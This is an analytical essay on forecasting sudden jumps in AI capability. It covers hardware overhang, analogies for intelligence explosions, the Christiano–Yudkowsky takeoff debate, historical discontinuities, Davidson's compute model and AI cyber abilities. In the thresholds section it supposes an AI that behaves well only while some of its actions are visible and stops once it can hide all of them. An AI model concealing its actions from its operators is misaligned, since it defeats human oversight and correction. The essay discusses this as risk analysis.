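1. Define success as it would matter in practice, and keep this strict score as the target of the forecast. Then divide the task into steps that a tester can check separately.
2. Test as many models as possible at close intervals of compute, with several training runs at the smaller sizes. Use the best available prompts and tools, and retest older models when better ones appear.
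3. For each model, record complete successes over many attempts, accuracy on every step, and the model's loss on a fixed text. On multiple-choice questions, also record the probability of each wrong option.
4. If no model succeeds at all, fine-tune the smaller ones on the task and see how much training they need.
5. Predict the results of a larger model that already exists but played no part in the fit. If that works, write down a range for the next model before anyone tests it.

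The hardest step deserves the most attention because failure on it can keep the strict score at zero while the average improves. If accuracy on that step is also zero, the forecaster has no trend to extend and should say so rather than predict continued failure.

If the strict score jumps anyway, the same records help to show why.

| Check | Result if scoring caused the jump | Result if the ability itself jumped |
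|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same answers with partial credit | Steady improvement across models | A jump at the same model |
| Give the smaller models many more attempts | Low but rising success | Still no success |
| Calculate the strict score from the earlier trend in step accuracy | Close to the observed score | Far below the observed score |
| Test models of intermediate size | Scores fill the gap along the predicted curve | Step accuracy still changes abruptly |

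Suppose two successive models had 80% and 90% accuracy per step, so the error rate halved. If it halves again, the next model will have 95% accuracy and complete the intrusion 36% of the time, up from 12%. That rise would look sudden only because the score measures the whole task, since accuracy per step would have improved at the expected rate. A score of 82% would mean that errors had fallen tenfold instead of twofold, and the forecaster should look for a change in the model's training, prompts or tools. The network's defender has reason to prepare in either case, since even the expected improvement triples the attacker's chance of success.

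## Hardware overhang and the fuse and kerosene analogies

A new AI model can have a larger and faster effect if the hardware to exploit it already exists. Forecasters call such hardware an overhang, and they use the word for two situations. In one, a developer owns enough chips to run a huge number of copies of a model it has just finished. In the other, companies have the money and chips to train a far larger model than anyone has tried. Either could turn steady growth in compute into a jump in AI's capabilities, or at least in its effects.

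### Running many copies of a finished model

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. Many more systems would probably follow soon after the first. If the software instead arrives while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful systems will be costly and rare.

*Why we need friendly AI* (2014) explains how such an overhang might build up. Computing power keeps doubling under Moore's law while researchers struggle to find the right algorithms. When they succeed, they can copy the AI across all the cheap hardware that has accumulated, and AIs soon outnumber people.

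Today's training methods create some overhang even without a long wait, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Suppose a cluster trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. It processed about 1.7 million tokens a second. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and generating text takes 2, so at equal utilisation the same cluster could generate three times as many, about 5.2 million tokens a second. That is enough for some 100,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. In general:

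copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time × tokens per second per copy)

The number of copies that the training hardware can run does not depend directly on the model's size, because a larger model needs proportionally more compute per token both to train and to run. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of training tokens grows with the square root of compute, so the hardware for a run of the same length with 100 times the compute could run only ten times as many copies.

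In practice the cluster could run fewer copies, mainly because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. To generate one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, whereas in training it reads them once for a large batch of tokens. Serving many users at once lets each reading produce a token for every user, but each conversation also takes up memory, and long ones take up a lot, which limits how many can be served together. One commenter calculated 12% utilisation for generating attempts in reinforcement learning, compared with 40% in pre-training. At 12%, the cluster could run less than a third as many copies as at 40%.

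| Assumption | Tokens per second | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Same utilisation as in training | 5.2 million | 104,000 |
| 12% utilisation instead of 40% | 1.6 million | 31,000 |
| 12% utilisation, half the chips kept for research | 0.8 million | 16,000 |

This gap may widen. A Stanford calculator of AI hardware growth uses an assumed 28% annual improvement in memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, while speed per chip has grown about 41% a year.

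The number of copies is also a poor guide to how much work they could do. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. If the copies do AI research, they need chips to run their experiments as well as themselves. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone.

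Leading developers already run models on a larger scale than in this example. OpenAI's customers used 15 billion tokens a minute in March 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Deep View. That is 250 million tokens a second, 48 times the example cluster's highest figure, though it may include text the models read as well as text they wrote. So when OpenAI finishes a better model, it upgrades the many copies already running, and the sudden change is in their capability rather than their number.

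### Paying for a much larger training run

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI published GPT-3, Andy Jones asked in *Are we in an AI overhang?* whether companies could already build something far more powerful. He estimated that GPT-3 had cost $5 million in compute and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so they could easily afford $1 billion for a model 100 times as large. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects within months.

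Jones also thought compute could become much cheaper. The $5 million estimate implied a price of about $1,000 for a day of computing at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With the cheapest graphics cards, the hardware cost could in theory fall to $25, though Jones suspected that other bottlenecks would prevent this.

Nobody spent the available money that quickly. GPT-4 appeared almost three years after GPT-3 and used about 67 times as much compute, which was close to the ordinary trend. Technical obstacles don't seem to explain the delay. Jones worried that the scaling laws would break down at less than three times GPT-3's compute, but they held for GPT-4. Jones also calculated that a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would need 10 trillion tokens of text, and Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama 3.1.

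A more likely explanation is that companies don't spend everything they could on an unproven product. Epoch AI argues that today's investors prefer to expand in steps when returns are uncertain. An overhang in money therefore shows how much growth is possible, but gives little indication of how soon it will happen.

### The fuse and the kerosene

One can picture compute growth as a flame travelling at a known speed along a fuse of unknown length. The hypothesis is that AI will change dramatically when compute reaches a certain level, and that we can't infer that level from the growth rate.

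Suppose a forecaster believes the change will come within the next 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute and considers every point equally likely. If compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year, the change has a 7% chance of coming in the first year. If it hasn't come after ten years, only 3 OOMs remain, and the chance for the following year is 23%. The forecaster would be more worried after those ten years, whereas someone extrapolating from experience would be less worried. Slowing the growth of compute would delay the change but not affect its size.

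The fuse analogy fits AI poorly in at least two ways. A fuse sets nothing off until the flame reaches the end, whereas AI models become more useful at every stage of compute growth. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which is like moving the end of the fuse closer while it burns. A forecaster who tracks only compute growth will therefore expect the change too late.

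In the kerosene analogy, by contrast, fuel leaks into a building for years, and the size of the eventual fire depends on how much has collected before someone strikes a match. The fuel stands for chips and data centres, and the match stands for a new algorithm that makes much better use of them. On this view, a breakthrough in 2030 would have a larger immediate effect than the same breakthrough in 2026, because more hardware would be available to run it.

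*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, an essay from August 2026, describes something close to a hardware overhang. It predicts that AI based on today's methods will learn slowly and that large expansions of compute will end after about 2032. But someone could invent a better kind of AI at any time, and it would scale up very quickly because the compute would already exist.

The kerosene analogy treats hardware (the fuel) and algorithmic breakthroughs (the match) as more separate than they are. Researchers find many of their new algorithms by running experiments on the same chips, so more hardware also makes a breakthrough more likely. Companies buy most of these chips because of demand for AI. And unlike kerosene, which burns only once, a chip can train a model, run it and then help train the next.

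The two hypotheses have different implications for delay. If compute is like a fuse, slower growth provides more time with no drawback. If it is like kerosene, holding back new algorithms while chip production continues provides more time now but makes the eventual jump bigger. Both could be partly true, since a change that requires a certain amount of compute could also have a larger effect when more hardware is available.

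### The first nuclear reactor

Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared AI that improves itself with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium by hand. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of further splits that each split causes. A chain reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of about 1.0006 with its 57th layer, and its output then doubled roughly every two minutes.

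In the analogy, *k* measures how much further improvement each improvement in AI produces. The builders added layer after layer to the pile with no dramatic result, until one more layer changed how the whole pile behaved. Steady growth in hardware or research could similarly lead to a sudden jump in capability.

But Fermi's team knew that the break was coming. Below the threshold, a pile multiplies the neutrons from an outside source by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The team had a theory that connected the neutron count to the threshold, so they could measure the neutrons as the pile grew and predict almost exactly which layer would be enough.

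AI researchers have no such theory. As a step towards one, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed that people on every side of the debate write down how much return they expect from each investment in intelligence, so that historical evidence could prove some of them wrong. Yudkowsky did not think hardware trends could replace this work, and in *Sustained Strong Recursion* he called Moore's law "a red herring" for forecasting when AI will arrive.

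The speed of a chain reaction also depends on how long each round takes. At a *k* of 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 rounds. The reaction in Fermi's reactor doubled in two minutes because it went through about ten rounds a second. Ord (2026) calls the length of a round the generation time, and argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that writers on AI have neglected it. Suppose every round of AI-assisted research makes AI 1.5 times as good at research. After a year, AI would be 1.5 times as good if a round takes a year, but about 130 times as good if a round takes a month.

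Ord shows that growth can't go to infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. That condition is hard to meet if a round includes a large training run, since GPT-6 Astra's probably took more than three months. But developers can try many improvements without a full run, so some rounds may be far shorter than others.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) develops the reactor comparison mathematically and adds a physical limit. Researchers can deploy an AI capability only if the available chips, power and cooling can support the compute it requires. Software might therefore improve fast enough to sustain a chain reaction while developers wait for data centres in which to use the results. A hardware overhang removes this wait, which connects the reactor and kerosene hypotheses. If the algorithms allow the reaction to grow, the amount of spare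 hardware determines how far it can go before developers have to build more.

### Dry tinder

The research group Forethought used a related image in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (July 2026). In it, people halt a fire outside their city and build huge structures to help them study and guide it, but they build them out of dry wood. If the fire escapes, it will spread much faster than before.

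The target is Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for developing superintelligence safely. The United States and China would agree to pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but keep adding compute, which they could use for safety research and for larger models that are easier to understand. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that with ten times the compute, an intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle of AI improving AI) would run about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

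These results depend heavily on the estimate of fivefold acceleration:

| Acceleration from ten times the compute | Length of a one-year explosion with 100 times the compute | With 10,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 23 days |
| 5-fold | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 10-fold | 4 days | 53 minutes |

They also assume that compute speeds up every step of the process equally. Suppose a tenth of the original year went on steps that more chips can't shorten, such as human approval or construction work. Even if everything else became 600 times faster, the explosion would still take about 37 days. Ord's point about generation time raises the same doubt, because the slowest steps set a minimum length for each round. A five-week explosion could still be too fast for governments to respond to, but it would leave more time to detect a violation than a 14-hour one.

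Forethought admits the analogy is flawed. In its version, the fire has to pass through the city eventually, and will make everyone rich if it does so safely. The tinder also includes software as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would ban the dangerous ones. Anyone who broke the agreement could use all the banned methods at once. As more countries and companies accumulated compute and software, more of them could also start a fast explosion.

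How much danger the extra compute adds depends on what would have happened without it. If a fast intelligence explosion was almost certain anyway, making it faster adds little danger. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented one, a plan that multiplies compute 10,000-fold could cause the explosion it was meant to control.

Plan A tries to deal with this by making each side's data centres easy for the other to destroy. The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Forethought doubts that either country would detect a violation quickly enough, or would respond by destroying most of its rival's AI industry and losing its own in return.

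Forethought leans towards the reverse policy of first stopping the addition of hardware and letting software improve slowly. Governments could bring more chips online later if that proved safer, but would find it much harder to get rid of existing data centres. The drawbacks Forethought names are that software leaks more easily than hardware and that gains from software may produce models whose reasoning people can't read.

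### Would a pause make the next jump larger?

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited hardware overhang as a reason to develop AI quickly. The argument is that if the best models always need a large part of the world's computing hardware, nobody can suddenly run thousands of copies of a new one, so capability rises gradually and society has time to adapt. A pause would let hardware accumulate and lead to a larger jump when it ended.

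Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds, which AI could cross quickly even without an overhang. An AI that needed much of the world's hardware might discover algorithms that let a thousand better AIs run on the same machines. They see plenty of room for such gains, since a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a person needs about as much as a large light bulb.

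They also point out that when a training run ends, its hardware becomes free to run copies of the new model. The calculation of 100,000 copies supports this. Racing ahead can't prevent that overhang, because the training run itself creates it.

Their main objection is that building more capable AI sooner doesn't make it safe if nobody knows how to give it the right goals. They consider Altman's argument an excuse, because he later rushed to build far more computing hardware. That is evidence about his motives and doesn't refute the argument. But it does expose a practical weakness in the argument, because developing AI quickly has also led companies to produce chips much faster. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025.

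The effect of a pause therefore depends on what happens to chip production. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The stock had been growing 3.3-fold a year, so about 14 million of them were less than a year old. Suppose governments had then stopped developers from training stronger models for two years. The last column applies the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast.

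| Chip sales during the pause | Stock after two years (H100-equivalents) | Increase in stock | Acceleration of a later explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | none | none |
| Same as in 2025 | 48 million | 2.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Growing 2.5-fold a year | 143 million | 7.1-fold | 3.9-fold |

If sales kept growing at that rate, the stock would reach 143 million with or without the pause. The pause would let more chips accumulate before a given breakthrough. It might also reduce sales if buyers expected no better models to use the chips for, though demand for existing models could keep sales high. The overhang argument is therefore a better reason to include chip production in a pause than to reject a pause.

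The argument has little historical support. AI Impacts looked for other technologies in which progress had paused and then jumped back to its old trend, and found no clear example. One reader objected that most technologies stop improving when people stop working on them, whereas AI may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper regardless. This is a fair reason to doubt that other technologies are a good guide to AI, but it doesn't show how large a jump would follow a pause.

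Algorithms would keep improving even if chips were limited. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined caps on how much computation a developer may perform and how much hardware it may own, and concluded that such caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Caps low enough to have some effect were 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier models in 2025. After a pause on hardware alone, developers could therefore have the same number of chips but much better algorithms to run on them.

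### From surplus to shortage

In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, May 2026), Steve Newman argued that the AI boom had itself come from an overhang, which was running out. He wrote that before ChatGPT, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI designs. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved to computers, where AI could do it.

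Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity had grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, but the seven-month doubling time in the same essay implies growth of only about 170-fold. Both figures far exceed what the chip industry could have achieved by expanding at its usual pace, so either one supports the claim that AI took over capacity from other uses.

By 2026 demand had overtaken supply, largely because AI agents can work for hours on a single request. Rents for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling, began to rise steeply. Newman cites a forecast that AI would use more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the standard memory chip, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Once AI uses most of the advanced chip factories, it can grow only as fast as companies build new factories.

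Others described the same shortage. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that several leading labs feared they had bought too little compute, only months after talk of an AI bubble had suggested they had bought too much. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a research group at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that even the company's own researchers couldn't get enough chips. By contrast, Boston Consulting Group analysts had forecast in Fortune (2024) that running generative AI would take only a third of the available computing power by 2028, even if demand was high.

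The shortage greatly weakens the kind of overhang Jones described. A model with 100 times Astra's estimated compute would need 9.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, training it would have taken every AI chip in the world at the end of 2025 four and a half months. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, it would cost about $94 billion, an eighth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. The $1 billion project that Jones proposed in 2020 was about 1% of the three companies' budgets. A smaller jump is still possible. OpenAI could have trained a model with ten times Astra's compute in about five months on the hardware it had at the end of 2025, if it had stopped serving customers and doing other research.

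The shortage does much less to prevent a developer from running many copies of a new model. The developer can load a better model onto the chips that were running the old one. If customers will pay more for the new model, the developer can also outbid other companies for rented chips. For this kind of jump, chips already in use matter as much as unsold ones.

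## Weighing steady progress against a sudden break

Spare hardware affects how far a sudden gain in AI could go, but it doesn't determine whether there will be one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects progress to stay gradual even when it becomes extremely fast, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a sudden break. In September 2021 Yudkowsky answered Christiano's 2018 essay on the subject passage by passage, and the two then debated the question in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

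How people should prepare depends on whether AI improves steadily or suddenly. If it improves in small steps, developers can test weak systems, learn from what goes wrong and persuade governments to act before dangerous systems exist. If it leaps, developers have to get everything right beforehand, without trial and error.

### Christiano's case for small steps

A team that can build an impressive machine this year could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, and people would have wanted that one too. Christiano concludes that where many people compete and invest, somebody will already have built the worse version, so large jumps happen only where few people were working on the problem. He explains AlphaGo's sudden lead over earlier Go programs this way, and expected fewer such surprises once AI attracted hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky mildly doubted that so much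 money would come, because regulators might keep the best products off the market. Investment has now reached that scale, with four companies alone planning to invest up to $740 billion in 2026.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. Before any system is great at improving AI, some system will be mediocre at it, so research should speed up gradually.

In the 2018 essay, Christiano made this view testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, fast enough for everyone to notice. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were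 about as confident as he was in the gradual outcome, giving it 69%.

### Yudkowsky's case for thresholds

Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system will have a slightly weaker predecessor, but he thinks a predecessor with 95% of the technology can easily have almost none of the impact. An hour before Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, they had a pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction. The Wright brothers did not first build prototypes that flew at a fifth of the speed. No cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

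Society also creates thresholds. Self-driving cars have little economic effect if regulators keep them off the roads, even if the cars can drive. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions from its operators still has a reason to behave well, but it loses that reason once it can hide all of them. Yudkowsky therefore expects world output to stay near its usual path until AI no longer needs anyone's permission, and he rejects the idea that output must first double over four years.

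Forecasters may also be able to find a smooth curve only in hindsight. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a small improvement. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, so a forecaster can't use it to predict which year will matter. OpenAI's loss curve has the same weakness, because nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

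Christiano replied that he would gladly forecast anything people care about, including revenue, jobs and benchmark scores, and asked Yudkowsky to propose a better measure. The request is fair, since nobody can test a forecast about an unnamed quantity. But regulation and concealment would hold down revenue and jobs in particular, so smooth growth in those measures wouldn't rule out a jump in ability.

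Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest about chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are similar but whose effects on the world are not. The two lineages separated about 7 million years ago, after roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same proportion of the 71 years since AI research began is about one year. Christiano objected that evolution wasn't selecting for science or technology, so a small change could bring out unused abilities. AI companies, he argued, do select for usefulness and wouldn't overlook an easy tenfold improvement. Yudkowsky answered that a few genetic changes still added a huge range of skills at once, which proves that such changes are possible. The example does prove that, but a single case under a different kind of selection is poor evidence of how likely they are in AI.

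### How often past technologies jumped

Historical records give a rough idea of how common large jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. AI Impacts measured how many years ahead of the previous trend each advance arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a discontinuity of 95 years.

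AI Impacts recorded every discontinuity of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result plainly fell outside it.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Discontinuities of more than ten years | 88 |
| Large discontinuities | 39 |
| Large and robust discontinuities | 14, caused by ten events |
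| Trends with at least one large and robust discontinuity | 12 of 38 |
| Trends with no discontinuity of more than ten years | 18 of 38 |

The ten events include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the atomic bomb, which put explosive power per kilogram about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. Some inventions known as revolutionary, such as penicillin, are not on the list. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a discontinuity of more than ten years, though the image recognition data covered only two years.

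Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, estimates that a trend has about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust discontinuity each year, or about 1% per decade. These jumps still accounted for 14% of all the progress in the trends. AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. AI Impacts separately reviewed arguments that AI is special and found none convincing enough to expect more than this base rate, though it considers the question open.

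This base rate offers limited reassurance about AI, because AI advances much faster than shipbuilding. METR's time horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, so a jump equal to ten years of progress would multiply it by ten billion. A two-year jump would multiply it by 100, which would transform AI, but AI Impacts would not have counted it. Its study is good evidence against enormous jumps but provides little evidence about jumps equal to a few months or years of progress.

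The causes of past jumps are more useful to a forecaster. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record for an ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Planes improved in both speed and range, and when their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped about fourfold. Gradual improvement of the kind Christiano describes had carried planes past the kind of threshold Yudkowsky describes.

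Grace argues that an observer could have predicted the similar jump that came with the first intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile has to travel at a certain speed to reach another continent, so anyone tracking rockets separately from planes could have calculated how far the speed record would rise. To do the same for AI, a forecaster would have to know which missing requirement keeps a growing ability from being useful.

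Grace also found that discontinuities were much more common in secondary features of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 measures of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying hardest to improve, though Grace had not tested the effect of effort directly. Fifteen of the trends also had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.

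The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve a researcher extends. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But ship growth had been accelerating, and on a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Several measures of AI have accelerated since 2024, so two forecasters can easily disagree for the same reason about whether a new model broke the trend.

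### Davidson's compute-based model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate how long a continuous transition would take. He measured the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably make the change within a year, whether or not they do. Automating the first 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

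The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), but he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible.
2. Estimate how fast effective compute will grow, by adding the growth rates of software quality, FLOP per dollar and spending. Davidson starts at 0.7 OOM a year, falling to 0.4 when the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5, crossing 4 OOMs takes eight years.
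3. Simulate the economy in more detail. Extra bottlenecks lengthen the transition to about 12 years. Letting AI take over part of the research, and so speed up software and hardware, shortens it to about five.
4. Repeat the simulation many times with different assumptions. The median is about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

Effective compute has recently grown faster than in the second step. The table shows how long the transition would take at three constant growth rates, without any extra acceleration from AI.

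| Gap in effective compute | 0.5 OOM a year (Davidson's average) | 0.88 OOM a year (compute 2.5-fold, algorithms threefold) | 1.18 OOM a year (compute fivefold, algorithms threefold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 2 years | 1.1 years | 10 months |
| 4 OOMs | 8 years | 4.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 8 OOMs | 16 years | 9.1 years | 6.8 years |

The size of the gap matters more than the growth rate, and it is the number Davidson knows least about. If the gap is only 1 OOM, a developer might not have to wait for growth. GPT-6 Astra used little more than 1% of the world's AI chips, so a developer could cross the gap in a single training run by using ten times as many chips.

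The model can't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky, because it assumes that ability rises continuously with effective compute and that nobody discovers a fundamentally new approach. Davidson acknowledges both assumptions. His personal estimate, which allows for breaks the model leaves out, has the same median but gives a 10% chance that the transition takes less than four months.

Scott Alexander commented on this result that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, but nobody would want to ski down it. Christiano's scenario can be just as steep. If each doubling of world output takes half as long as the one before, a one-year doubling ends only three years after a four-year doubling does.

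Steady but fast progress can also look like a jump if people measure it rarely. When the time horizon grows tenfold a year, someone who tests the latest models every two months sees it rise about 1.5-fold each time, while someone who tests once a year sees a tenfold increase. Frequent testing would restore some of the warning that gradual progress offers, but it wouldn't give governments more time to pass a law.

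### Byrnes's case for a new kind of algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks that large language models will never reach superintelligence, and that the break will come when someone eventually discovers a different learning algorithm that can. His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the brain have to fit into the genome, so its basic design can't be very complicated. Yet that design allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for.

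Byrnes guesses that such an algorithm could train a human-level AI on something like one gaming graphics card. Once the algorithm did anything impressive, superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of further research and arrive within two years, possibly during the same training run. Nobody could then predict the jump from compute trends, because the run that produced it would be far too small to notice.

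Some critics repeat Christiano's argument that if a low-compute algorithm were so valuable, somebody would probably have found it, or at least a partial version worth selling. Byrnes concedes that such discoveries are rare but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. AI Impacts argues that the low base rate already includes the many simple things society has invented before.

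Byrnes also explains why a partial version might attract little notice. A language model picks up human knowledge by imitating text, so it becomes useful early. An algorithm that learned as people do would have to work most things out for itself, and might look worse than existing products until it was nearly as capable as a person. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself board games from scratch, needed a lot of training to reach the level of a skilled player but little more to go far beyond it.

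The hardware estimate is harder to defend. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If each corresponds to one byte, a copy needs 100 terabytes of memory, about 3,000 times as much as a gaming card with 32 gigabytes. A connection may hold less than a byte, but Byrnes's estimate is right only if the brain is extremely wasteful. Several alternatives to the transformer language model have also matched it without doing much better, which suggests that design matters less than scale. However, all these designs may share a weakness, because developers train them on similar text in a similar way.

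Hardware trends do affect how likely this scenario is. One estimate of the computation a brain performs while a person grows up is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and *On AI and Compute* gives 10²⁵ FLOP. At the 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar that xAI paid for Grok 4, experiments of that size cost between $300,000 and $10 million. If price-performance keeps rising 1.49-fold a year, they will cost about a seventh as much in five years. More people will then be able to try unusual algorithms at the scale of a brain, which makes a discovery more likely, but we can't tell from the trend how much more likely or when it would happen.

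### When AI does the research

A break could also come from the current kind of AI, if it takes over the work of improving itself. Suppose 2,000 researchers at one company triple the efficiency of its algorithms every year. Efficiency then doubles every 7.6 months, and each doubling takes about 1,260 researcher-years. If the company could run 31,000 copies of an AI as good as its researchers, they would do the same work in 15 days. Capability would no longer depend on hardware growth, because the company would get more from the chips it already had.

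Christiano is probably right that mediocre self-improvement will come first, but that stage may not give much warning. Yudkowsky objects that a nuclear chain reaction behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001, and that the mediocre stage might last a month. Alexander doubts the comparison, since improvements to an AI don't die out as neutrons do. He thinks the question is whether each breakthrough makes the next one come sooner, because the AI is smarter, or later, because the easy ideas are gone.

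A small difference here has little effect at first and an enormous one later. Suppose the first breakthrough takes a year.

| Each breakthrough takes | Time for 3 breakthroughs | Time for 10 | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% less time than the last | 2.9 years | 8.0 years | 20 years |
| The same time | 3.0 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| 5% more time than the last | 3.2 years | 12.6 years | 2,610 years |

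After three breakthroughs, the first and last cases differ by less than four months, a gap too small to detect in the noisy records of AI progress. So a forecaster could watch the early stages of self-improvement closely and still not know whether it would keep accelerating or slow down.

Scarce compute could prevent a runaway even if AI provides unlimited research labour, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Davidson represents such limits with a standard formula from economics, the CES production function. A simple version for AI research is

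research speed = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of research labour and K is the compute available for experiments, both relative to today. ρ measures how well one can replace the other. As ρ becomes more negative, the result is limited more by whichever of the two is scarcer. In the table, K stays at today's level and only L increases.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
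|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3.2 times as fast | 32 times as fast | No limit |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 32 times as fast |
| −0.5 | 2.3 times as fast | 3.8 times as fast | 4 times as fast |
| −1 | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 times as fast | 2 times as fast |

With ρ at −0.5, even an infinite number of AI researchers could make progress only four times as fast. Beyond that limit, research would speed up only in proportion to the compute for experiments, so its pace would again depend on the hardware trend. With ρ at −0.2, the limit is 32 times, enough to fit three decades of progress into a year. Multiplying labour by ten gives such similar results in these cases that it is hard to tell from today's data which one is right.

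AI researchers might get more from their compute by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, but that wouldn't work for every idea. The transformer's advantage barely shows up in small models, so a laboratory with many brilliant researchers and few chips could have missed it.

### Evidence from Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent test of whether a skill can jump in a well-funded field. Epoch AI placed it about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. A seven-month lead would not have counted as a discontinuity in the AI Impacts study, but it is a substantial gain in AI, because a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows almost fourfold in that time.

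Weaker versions of Mythos Preview's abilities came first. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' security tasks. Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work that would take professionals days.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* shows that a competitor has caught up, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also far above the earlier trend. This supports Christiano's view that competitors soon fill a gap, but it also makes the departure from the trend harder to dismiss as a fluke of one model. If later models stay above the earlier trend, Mythos Preview will have marked a change of pace. In Grace's trends, sharp changes of pace usually came with a jump.

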